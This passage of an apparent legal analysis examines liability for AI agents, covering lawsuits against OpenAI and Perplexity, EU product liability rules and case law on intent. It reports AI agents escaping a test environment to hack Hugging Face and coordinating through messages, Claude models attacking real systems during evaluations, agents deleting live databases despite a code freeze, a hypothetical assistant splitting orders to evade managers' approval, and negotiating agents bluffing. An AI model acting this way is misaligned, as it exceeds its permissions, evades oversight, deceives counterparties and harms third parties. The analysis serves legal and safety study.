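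The distinction is difficult to apply to a language model, because its design shows in the words it produces. If a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, one could describe the problem as harmful expression or as a missing safeguard. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective.

Florida used the defective-product theory against ChatGPT a few months later. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, also includes negligence, public nuisance and several other claims. The state argues that ChatGPT is defective under both tests for design. It says that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that OpenAI could have reduced the danger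 with feasible alternatives, such as leaving out the harmful features and following its own scientists' advice on safety testing.

For the second argument, Florida would have to identify a different way of training, filtering or testing the model that would have prevented the harm without making the model much less useful. This requires more detail than proposing a clear design change, such as leaving out memory, because nobody can simply delete a model's tendency to give dangerous advice.

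Florida also pleads that ChatGPT is defective "when it leaves Defendants' control". This wording is standard for physical products such as lawnmowers, but ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI manages. The Attorney General describes a series of updates, a memory feature that OpenAI added in 2024, and a default setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve ChatGPT. A court may treat each release as the moment when the product left OpenAI's control, but OpenAI could still change the system afterwards, which most manufacturers cannot do with their products.

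Some of the alleged harms also involve intervening acts. Florida blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, but a deliberate decision to shoot people is usually a clear break in the chain of causation. The state answers that such harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in them. This argument may be more convincing if ChatGPT encouraged a user who was hesitating than if it supplied facts to someone who had already decided.

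### Software, learning and control in European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and deals with several of these problems directly. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, although free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take all circumstances into account, including:

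- the effect of any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features after the product reaches the market
- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
- the moment when it reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it afterwards, the moment when it left that control.

A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or is merely able to supply software updates. By this definition, a company that runs a model on its own servers normally keeps control while it offers the service.

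Article 11 of the directive generally excuses a manufacturer who proves that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. But the manufacturer cannot use this defence if software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update caused the defect, and that cause was within its control. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

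Most current AI agents do not change their trained model while they work, but they store notes and read new documents. It is unclear whether this counts as continuing to learn under article 7. The answer may not matter much, because the article's list is not exhaustive, so a court can consider the effect of memory anyway.

For the injured visitor, the European Union rules would work roughly as follows:

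1. The firm counts as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The developer of the language model made a component, and is also liable if that component made the assistant defective.
2. The visitor must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link. If the visitor presents a plausible case, the court can order the firm to disclose evidence such as the assistant's records, and will presume a defect if the firm fails to do so.
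3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the visitor shows they are likely. The firm can try to rebut this.
4. The cleaner's part in the accident does not reduce the firm's liability to the visitor. Article 13 says so of any third party's act or omission.
5. The developer escapes if it proves that the defect was due to the firm's design of the assistant, for example because its instructions mentioned only cost.

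The firm and the developer could also argue that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was within the manufacturer's control. That control continues after release if the developer can still update the model, so the developer cannot rely only on what scientists knew at launch. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

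Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used professionally. The firm could not use the directive to recover money it lost on the twelve-month contract.

Member states must bring national laws into force by 9 December 2026. A directive does not normally give people rights they can enforce directly against a private company, so if a state misses the deadline, its courts will have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. The new rules cover products that first reach the market or enter service from that date, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. This may cause disputes over AI services that started before then and have changed substantially since.

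### California's suit against OpenAI

California's approach does not depend on fitting the AI system into any of the four models. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Product liability would suit this case badly, since OpenAI was still testing these experimental models and had not sold them to anyone.

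The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) makes two claims. One is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. The other is unfair competition, which under California law includes unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring.

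Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

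Public nuisance claims have a mixed record against companies whose products cause widespread harm. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld a ruling that former makers of lead paint had to pay to remove it from older homes, because they had promoted it while knowing of the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought the state was trying to use nuisance in place of product liability. California's case against OpenAI differs from both because it concerns the company's own testing, not something that customers bought and used.

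The state attributes the hack to OpenAI throughout, calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

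The California Attorney General also says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", which is compatible with the claim about foreseeability because a harm can be foreseeable even when its details are not. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open can foresee that the tiger may attack a visitor, without knowing which one or when. Similarly, if OpenAI knew that its models could hack computers and sometimes ignored limits, it could foresee that they might attack an outside company, even if it could not predict which one or how.

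According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. In the statement, he referred to "misaligned model activity" but did not argue that the agents, rather than the company, were responsible.

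Pusateri's point about other labs is a reasonable objection to suing only one of them, but it may be less helpful on foreseeability. If the labs had identified the problem before July, it is harder for OpenAI to say that it could not have anticipated this kind of attack.

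## Laws that ask who acted and who intended

A company can be liable in negligence without having meant to do anything wrong, but some statutes apply only if a particular person did something, or did it knowingly or on purpose. The law firm Shumaker points out that words such as "knows", "intends" and "accesses" may force a court to decide whose conduct and intent count when an AI agent does the work. Judges can often avoid that question in a contract dispute by asking how things looked to the other side, but they usually can't under a criminal statute.

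The leading American case so far concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and thereby obtains information. Victims who lose at least $5,000 in a year can also sue, but they must prove the same offence, including intent.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, as other browsers do, but it includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can carry out tasks on websites. If a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it works roughly like this:

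1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore influence what happens on Amazon's site, but they never contact Amazon's servers directly.

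Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter its store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to give the Assistant a label that would have identified it to websites as an AI agent and let Amazon block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the customers' permission made no difference because Amazon had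 not given its own.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a site that combined people's contacts from several social networks and, with its users' consent, caused promotional messages to go out on Facebook. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power also needed Facebook's permission and had broken the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

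Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold. At the hearing in June, according to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The court cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, gave the panel's reasons:

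1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That means a person, which in law includes a company.
2. However advanced the Assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It therefore cannot itself have accessed Amazon's computers.
3. The question is then whether Perplexity used the Assistant to access them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one.
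4. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entering.
5. It is therefore the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The digital rights group EFF points out that Hinderaker's question about intent turned out to be irrelevant. If Perplexity did not access the computers at all, there is no need to ask whether it did so intentionally.

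Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil case like Amazon's, because the words of the CFAA have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Amazon's interpretation would have extended a law against hacking to a new kind of conduct. It might also have made ordinary shoppers guilty of conspiring with Perplexity or helping it break in.

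The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*. Smith noted that the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mainly discussed authorization. The panel also did not equate the Assistant with the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to its users. A lower court had found no access in that case, but the Assistant does more than collect data.

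The California statute fits the ruling less well, because it also covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else's computer to be accessed. Perplexity arguably causes access whenever its servers instruct the Assistant to open a page. Smith answered that the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user. That answer does not explain why it couldn't be both the user and Perplexity.

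The panel decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to prove access. The law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost enough money to sue. The panel also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether closer control over the Assistant could amount to entering Amazon's servers. In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

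Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did more than the judges believed, it may be able to reopen the question of access. Amazon has also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorized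 AI agents violate the conditions its customers agreed to.

### Whose tool was it?

The fact that the Assistant is not a person does little to help Perplexity, since someone who uses a crowbar to enter a house has still broken in. The outcome depends on who was using the Assistant. The shopper chose the task, while Perplexity's servers worked out the steps. The panel decided that the shopper was the user, largely because only the shopper's computer was in contact with Amazon's.

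That cannot be enough in general, because hackers often work through other people's computers. Someone who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to attack a bank has accessed the bank's computers, even if the hacker's own computer never contacts them. Perplexity's case is different because the shoppers wanted the Assistant in their browsers and told it what to do. The ruling would be firmer if it relied on this directly.

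Contact between computers may also be a poor test for future systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns developers that a court might decide differently if an agent communicated with a website's servers without going through the user's device. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) notes that agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. Two shoppers could then make the same request for the same purpose, and only the provider whose agent ran on its own servers would risk being treated as a hacker.

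Wu proposes asking whether the agent was acting for the user or for the provider. If it was carrying out a user's request, the provider would presumptively share the user's permission to enter the site. The provider would lose this protection if the site's owner showed that a particular visit served the provider's own ends. Wu takes the idea from agency law's limits on an agent's authority.

The two tests give different answers when the facts change:

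| Facts | Who accesses the shop, going by direct contact | Whether the shopper's permission covers the provider, on Wu's test |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper asks an agent in the browser to buy batteries from Amazon | The shopper | Yes |
| The shopper makes the same request to an agent on the provider's servers | Probably the provider | Yes |
| The shopper asks for batteries, and an agent in the browser chooses Amazon | The shopper | Probably, if the shopper may use Amazon |
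| An agent in the shopper's browser visits Amazon unasked, to collect prices for its provider | The shopper | No |

The last result would be hard to defend if direct contact were the only test. A court could probably avoid that result by finding that the provider controlled the agent so closely that the provider itself had entered Amazon's servers. The panel left that possibility open.

When the agent chooses the shop, it is less clear that the user accessed its computers intentionally. Arguably, the user intends to visit whichever shop the agent picks, like a passenger who asks a taxi driver for the nearest chemist. That is less convincing if the agent detects, without being asked, that the batteries are low and visits a shop the user has never heard of. On Davidson's theory, the user might still have accessed the shop's computers by switching the agent on, much as the naval officer who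 tried to order tea sank a ship. But the user would not have done so intentionally, and the CFAA covers only intentional access.

Wu's test has difficulties too. A website's operator cannot see what the user asked for, so it may struggle to show that a visit served the provider. Wu replies that the operator can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain further evidence through the courts. The test is also less helpful when the agent does something that serves neither the user nor the provider. For example, an agent looking for batteries might enter a restricted part of a shop's system. Wu's exception does not apply because the provider gains nothing, but the provider cannot share the shopper's permission either, because the shopper had no permission to enter that part.

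The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), compares the ruling with two older cases. In one, *Cablevision*, a company let customers record television programmes on its equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That holding supports treating the shopper as the one who acted, but it also counts against relying on system architecture, since the copies were on the company's own servers.

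*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) points the other way. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying up scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, even though the brokers operated the software. Perplexity's decision not to label the Assistant also made blocking harder.

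Goldman wonders whether the new ruling implies that Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether Amazon ought to win on other grounds. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help their users. A provider would become the one who acted once its help crossed some "currently invisible line". This approach could reconcile the cases, but it would make litigation expensive and hard to predict.

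Treating the shoppers as the ones who acted also exposes them to possible legal claims. The panel worried that Amazon's interpretation would make them accomplices, but under the panel's own interpretation they are the only people who accessed Amazon's computers. Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue them for that access. By Wu's reasoning, a hacking claim should fail because shoppers are entitled to enter their own accounts, whatever software they use. A claim for breaking Amazon's terms is more plausible, though Wu found no sign in the record that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant.

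### A software company as an agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, another judge of the California court hearing Amazon's case allowed a claim against Workday because of the work its software did. Workday sells software that scores, sorts and screens job applications. Derek Mobley, who applied for jobs through it without success, alleges that it discriminates by race, age and disability.

The federal laws against discrimination at work apply mainly to employers, and Workday argued that it was not one. In July 2024, the court let the claims proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found that Workday could plausibly be an "agent" of its customers, who had delegated to it their usual work of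 rejecting or advancing candidates. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

The agent here is Workday, not its software, so the ruling is compatible with the view that a program cannot be a legal agent. The software matters as evidence of what Workday was doing for its customers. If the software had only stored applications, Workday would have been more like a supplier of filing cabinets. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court also wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. Without the agency theory, employers could hand part of the hiring decision to a company that the discrimination laws did not cover.

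The Ninth Circuit asked which computer made contact with Amazon, while the *Mobley* court asked whose work the system was doing. On the *Mobley* court's approach, Comet's Assistant was doing the shopper's work, which suggests that Perplexity could be the shopper's agent. That alone would not settle Amazon's claim, because under *Power Ventures* an agent that enters a site may need permission from the site's owner as well as from the user. On Wu's account, by contrast, the agent shares the user's permission to enter.

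Mobley also has an advantage that Amazon lacked, because he does not have to prove intent. He alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone meant it to. The court has to determine what the system did and on whose behalf, but not whether anyone at Workday wanted to exclude older applicants.

The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. On 16 May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for Mobley to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants who choose to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts the potential group in the millions. In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. The court refused to dismiss the claims, according to HR Dive. Mobley's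 request to represent a wider class was still pending when Law360 published *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

### When nobody intended the act

Intent is hardest to find when an AI system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, as when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A person who did the same thing deliberately would very likely have broken the CFAA. But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts told Bloomberg current laws may not be adequate for AI agents that go wrong. The CFAA, the main hacking law, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the blame belongs to the company that built a model or the business that used it.

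If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, the agents cannot have committed the offence, whatever their internal states, because they are not persons. OpenAI could have committed it, because it is a company. It may also be clearer that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers than that Perplexity accessed Amazon's, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no customer had asked them to do anything.

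It is difficult to show that OpenAI did so intentionally. A company's intentions normally come from its staff, and running a test in a closed environment does not show that they intended to enter another company's computers. Gervais and Nay treat the decision to deploy a system as the source of the intent behind an automated contract, but this reasoning applies only if the system does the kind of thing its owner deployed it to do.

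Criminal law has ways to reach people who act through something else, but they all depend on what somebody had in mind:

- Someone who tricks a child into stealing is guilty of the theft. In the same way, someone who tells an AI agent to steal data can be guilty of hacking.
- American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. This could apply to a developer who suspected that its agents had escaped and chose not to check.
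- Someone who discovers that an agent is inside another company's computers and leaves it running has a much weaker claim that the access was unintentional from then on.

Carelessness, however serious, is not enough to convict someone of hacking. Even the CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. California's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" would therefore be more useful in a negligence case than in a hacking prosecution.

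Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an AI agent's conduct might be criminal if a person did the same, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Suppose the purchasing assistant guesses a supplier's password and reads its files to find the lowest price it would accept. A human buyer who did this would probably have committed a crime. But the assistant is not a person, and the developer had never heard of the supplier. Wu would look for the intent in the user the agent was acting for, but that user, the firm, had asked only for low costs.

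The supplier could not sue under the CFAA either, because a civil claim requires the same intentional access. It could sue for negligence, but courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, even when somebody was careless. So Weil's warning could come true, though not if, for example, the firm had promised in its contract to keep out of the supplier's systems.

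This result is defensible in criminal law, because punishment implies blame, and there may be nobody to blame for a break-in that no one wanted. This argument is weaker if a company learns that its agents tend to break into other systems when given vague goals and then purposely gives them only such goals. The rule about deliberately avoiding the facts might cover the company, but prosecutors would have to prove what its managers suspected.

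## Runtime-emergent behaviour: how it arises and what has been observed

The difficult cases in contract, tort and criminal law mostly start in the same way, with an AI system doing something that nobody asked it to do. Runtime-emergent behaviour is conduct of this sort that meets three conditions:

1. Nobody specified it. Neither the developer nor the user, including any firm that deploys the system, programmed it, requested it or deliberately trained the model to do it.
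2. It arises while the system runs, not while the developer is training the model.
3. It results from the model and its deployment context together. The same model might well have behaved differently in another context, and so might another model in the same context.

Gervais and Nay describe something similar when they write of an "autonomy gap" between people's initial instructions and what a system ends up doing.

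"Runtime-emergent behaviour" is a descriptive term with no settled meaning in law. The European Union's product liability directive covers products that keep learning after release, and UNCITRAL's model law covers unexpected outcomes, but neither category matches it exactly. Runtime-emergent behaviour can be foreseeable in kind even if nobody can predict the details.

Whether anyone specified an action depends on how one describes it, as Anscombe and Davidson would expect. The firm told its purchasing assistant to buy stock, so it specified the three £9,000 orders as "buying stock" but not as "keeping a large purchase away from the managers". The second description is the one that matters in a dispute.

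Several other things resemble runtime-emergent behaviour:

- **Random variation.** A language model's output varies partly by chance. Suppose the firm reran the assistant 100 times from just before it split the order. If it split the order in two of the reruns, the original split was mostly bad luck. If it did so in 80, the situation made splitting likely.
- **Malfunction.** This is a failure of some part to do what its makers built it to do. If the approval check had crashed and let through a single order for £27,000, that would have been a malfunction. In fact the check worked, and the assistant's orders were all below the limit.
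- **Misuse.** Here a person wants the result and uses the system to get it, like a manager who tells the assistant to split orders so that head office won't notice. An outsider who hides an instruction in a product listing has also specified what the system does, so the first condition should exclude that case too.
- **Further training after release.** This changes the model. Stored notes can have a similar effect on behaviour, but the model stays the same, and deleting the notes reverses the change.
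- **Abilities that appear with scale.** Researchers also call an ability "emergent" if large models have it and smaller ones do not. That is a fact about what models can do, whereas runtime-emergent behaviour is something that a particular system does.

### Who controls what

At least six things influence what an AI agent does, and different people control them.

The company that builds an AI agent usually gives it standing rules, the deployer adds its own, and the user makes the request. A purchasing firm told its assistant to keep stock up at the lowest cost but didn't explain why managers approve large orders. The instructions therefore gave the assistant a reason to save time and money, but no reason to value a manager's opinion.

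An agent also reads documents as it works, often written by people who don't know that an agent will read them. Somebody at the firm recorded how long approvals took, perhaps to encourage managers to be quicker. The assistant read those records when the firm urgently needed goods, and found delays of several days.

The deployer chooses the agent's tools and permissions, but whoever built the connected systems decides what each permission allows. The firm's ordering system applied its limit to each order separately. If it had applied the limit to a week's total orders from the same supplier, splitting orders would not have avoided it.

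It is harder to say who is responsible for an agent's memory. The system writes the notes, while the deployer decides how long to keep them and whether a person reads them. Suppose the assistant had noted in its first month that orders below £10,000 went out the same day. The note would have been true, and a manager who read it would have seen no reason to delete it. A few weeks later, the assistant could have inferred from it that splitting a £27,000 order into smaller ones would get the goods quickly.

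The model forms sub-goals while planning. No person writes them, though the developer influences them by training the model to complete tasks. The assistant may have gone from "get the goods soon" to "avoid anything that takes several days" and then to "keep each order below £10,000". A good buyer might have the first two goals. Only the third, which follows easily from the second, defeats the purpose of the firm's rule.

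Finally, the assistant may deal with other agents that have their own deployers. If the supplier used a sales agent, nobody would have controlled both sides of the conversation, and that agent might have offered to ship three £9,000 lots immediately. The firm's records would then show its assistant accepting a convenient offer, although the idea of splitting the order came from the supplier's software.

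The firm controlled most of what led to the split orders, including the instructions, the records, the approval limit and the storage of notes. But no one there may have considered how these would work together. Each was reasonable by itself, and different employees may have been responsible for them.

### Persistence and bluffing in experiments

Courts often infer that someone acted on purpose if that person kept pursuing the same result and changed methods when something got in the way. Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave like this.

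In the first, an agent had to build a small web service that required users to log in. While it worked, the researchers introduced up to four kinds of problem: missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, they randomly varied the order and severity of the problems. They recorded how many approaches the agent tried, whether it recovered, how soon it gave up, and whether it swapped the task for a related one, which they call goal drift.

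The agent did not change its goal in any of the 50 trials. When a command failed, it rarely just repeated it and usually tried something else, sometimes switching to another programming language. It completed the task most often when all four problems occurred together. Gervais and Nay think this is because small repairs could not work in that case, so the agent had to abandon its original approach.

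Finding no goal drift in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the surprising result for the hardest trials rests on fewer still. A bigger limitation for this report is that all the obstacles were technical faults. Working round a missing file is part of an agent's job, but working round an approval rule may defeat the rule's purpose. The experiment does not show whether agents treat the two differently.

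In the second experiment, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated a software licence. The buyer's agent had to keep the cost down, keep the terms flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's agent had to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a model contract or any advice on tactics.

All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. The contracts contained terms that appeared in neither agent's instructions. The agents also made false claims to improve their bargaining position, such as invented budget limits. Gervais and Nay conclude that misrepresentation is a predictable result of letting such systems negotiate.

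The agents bluffed without being told to, probably because language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including a lot of advice on haggling. An obvious next step would be to repeat the negotiations with an instruction to make only true statements. If the bluffing stopped, the main cause would be that the deployer had not included such an instruction. If it continued, the developer's training of the model would be a more likely cause.

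Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only a few aspects of autonomy under controlled conditions, and that the results do not represent all AI systems or show that any system is conscious or a moral agent. They report few figures and do not name the models they tested, which makes the experiments hard to repeat. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human guidance. They present this as another example of the autonomy gap, but it is also a reason to have the results checked independently.

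### Deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data.

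The agent could do this because it found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

Railway, the company that hosted the database, gives a compatible account. Writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that the token gave the widest access possible. Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault for the token's broad access. Crane says Railway did not let customers limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the set-up process did not make clear which one to choose.

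When Crane wrote, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup, and its customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its system so that customers can undo any deletion within 48 hours. Previously, this protection covered deletions made through its website but not those made by programs that sent commands directly.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, though Crane calls this one a confession. One of the rules it cited covered destructive commands in a program for tracking changes to code, which the agent had not used for the deletion. A careful human programmer would have seen that the same reasoning applied to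 a database, even though the rule did not mention databases.

Another agent had done something similar nine months earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that a Replit agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though its user, Lemkin, had imposed a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes. The agent described its actions as "a catastrophic failure on my part". Lemkin called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but asked how anyone could use it for live systems if it ignored orders and deleted databases.

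In a third case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased a live database of course records. According to Fortune (2026), Grigorev had made a mistake in setting up his new laptop, so the software could not distinguish the live system from disposable copies. It was supposed to remove duplicates but destroyed the live system instead. Grigorev did want something deleted, but his mistake led the agent to the wrong target. His case is closer to Davidson's example of someone who deliberately spills a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, than to the PocketOS case, where nobody wanted anything deleted.

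### Told that it was a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models broke into real organisations' systems in six of those runs.

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

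Three models were involved, and each behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of programs, and 15 real systems installed it. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
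- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic initially described these events as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had believed what they were told. It withdrew this explanation in a later assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about the harm they might cause. The assessment also describes a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

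This kind of behaviour can occur without a false statement about the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model still took unauthorised actions.

For the later assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the original runs, usually after editing the evidence available to them. This is about as close as one can get to changing a person's circumstances without changing the person.

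| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Made it clearer that the environment was real | It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same |
| Mythos 5 | Gave it unambiguous evidence that the environment was real | It stopped |
| Mythos 5 | Showed it the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier record | It was much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system |
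| Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead significantly less often |
| Research model | Restarted it during the original run | It usually continued the attack, although it had originally stopped |

The third result is good evidence that behaviour can come from the deployment context. The model and each piece of evidence were the same, but hours of accumulated work on the task seem to have affected how the model interpreted that evidence. The last result shows the risk of judging a system by a single run. In July, Anthropic suggested that the research model's decision to stop might be a sign that newer models behave better. It now says the decision may have been luck.

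Anthropic also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the situation the same and changing the model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation. This time they were right, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the internet. Still, the difference of about 50 percentage points shows that behaviour depends on the model as well as its context.

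### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident over which California is suing OpenAI involved many more agents. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed records of about 1,300 agents.

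In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was meant to work alone and use only the weakness named in its task. Some agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a service they shared, and started leaving messages there.

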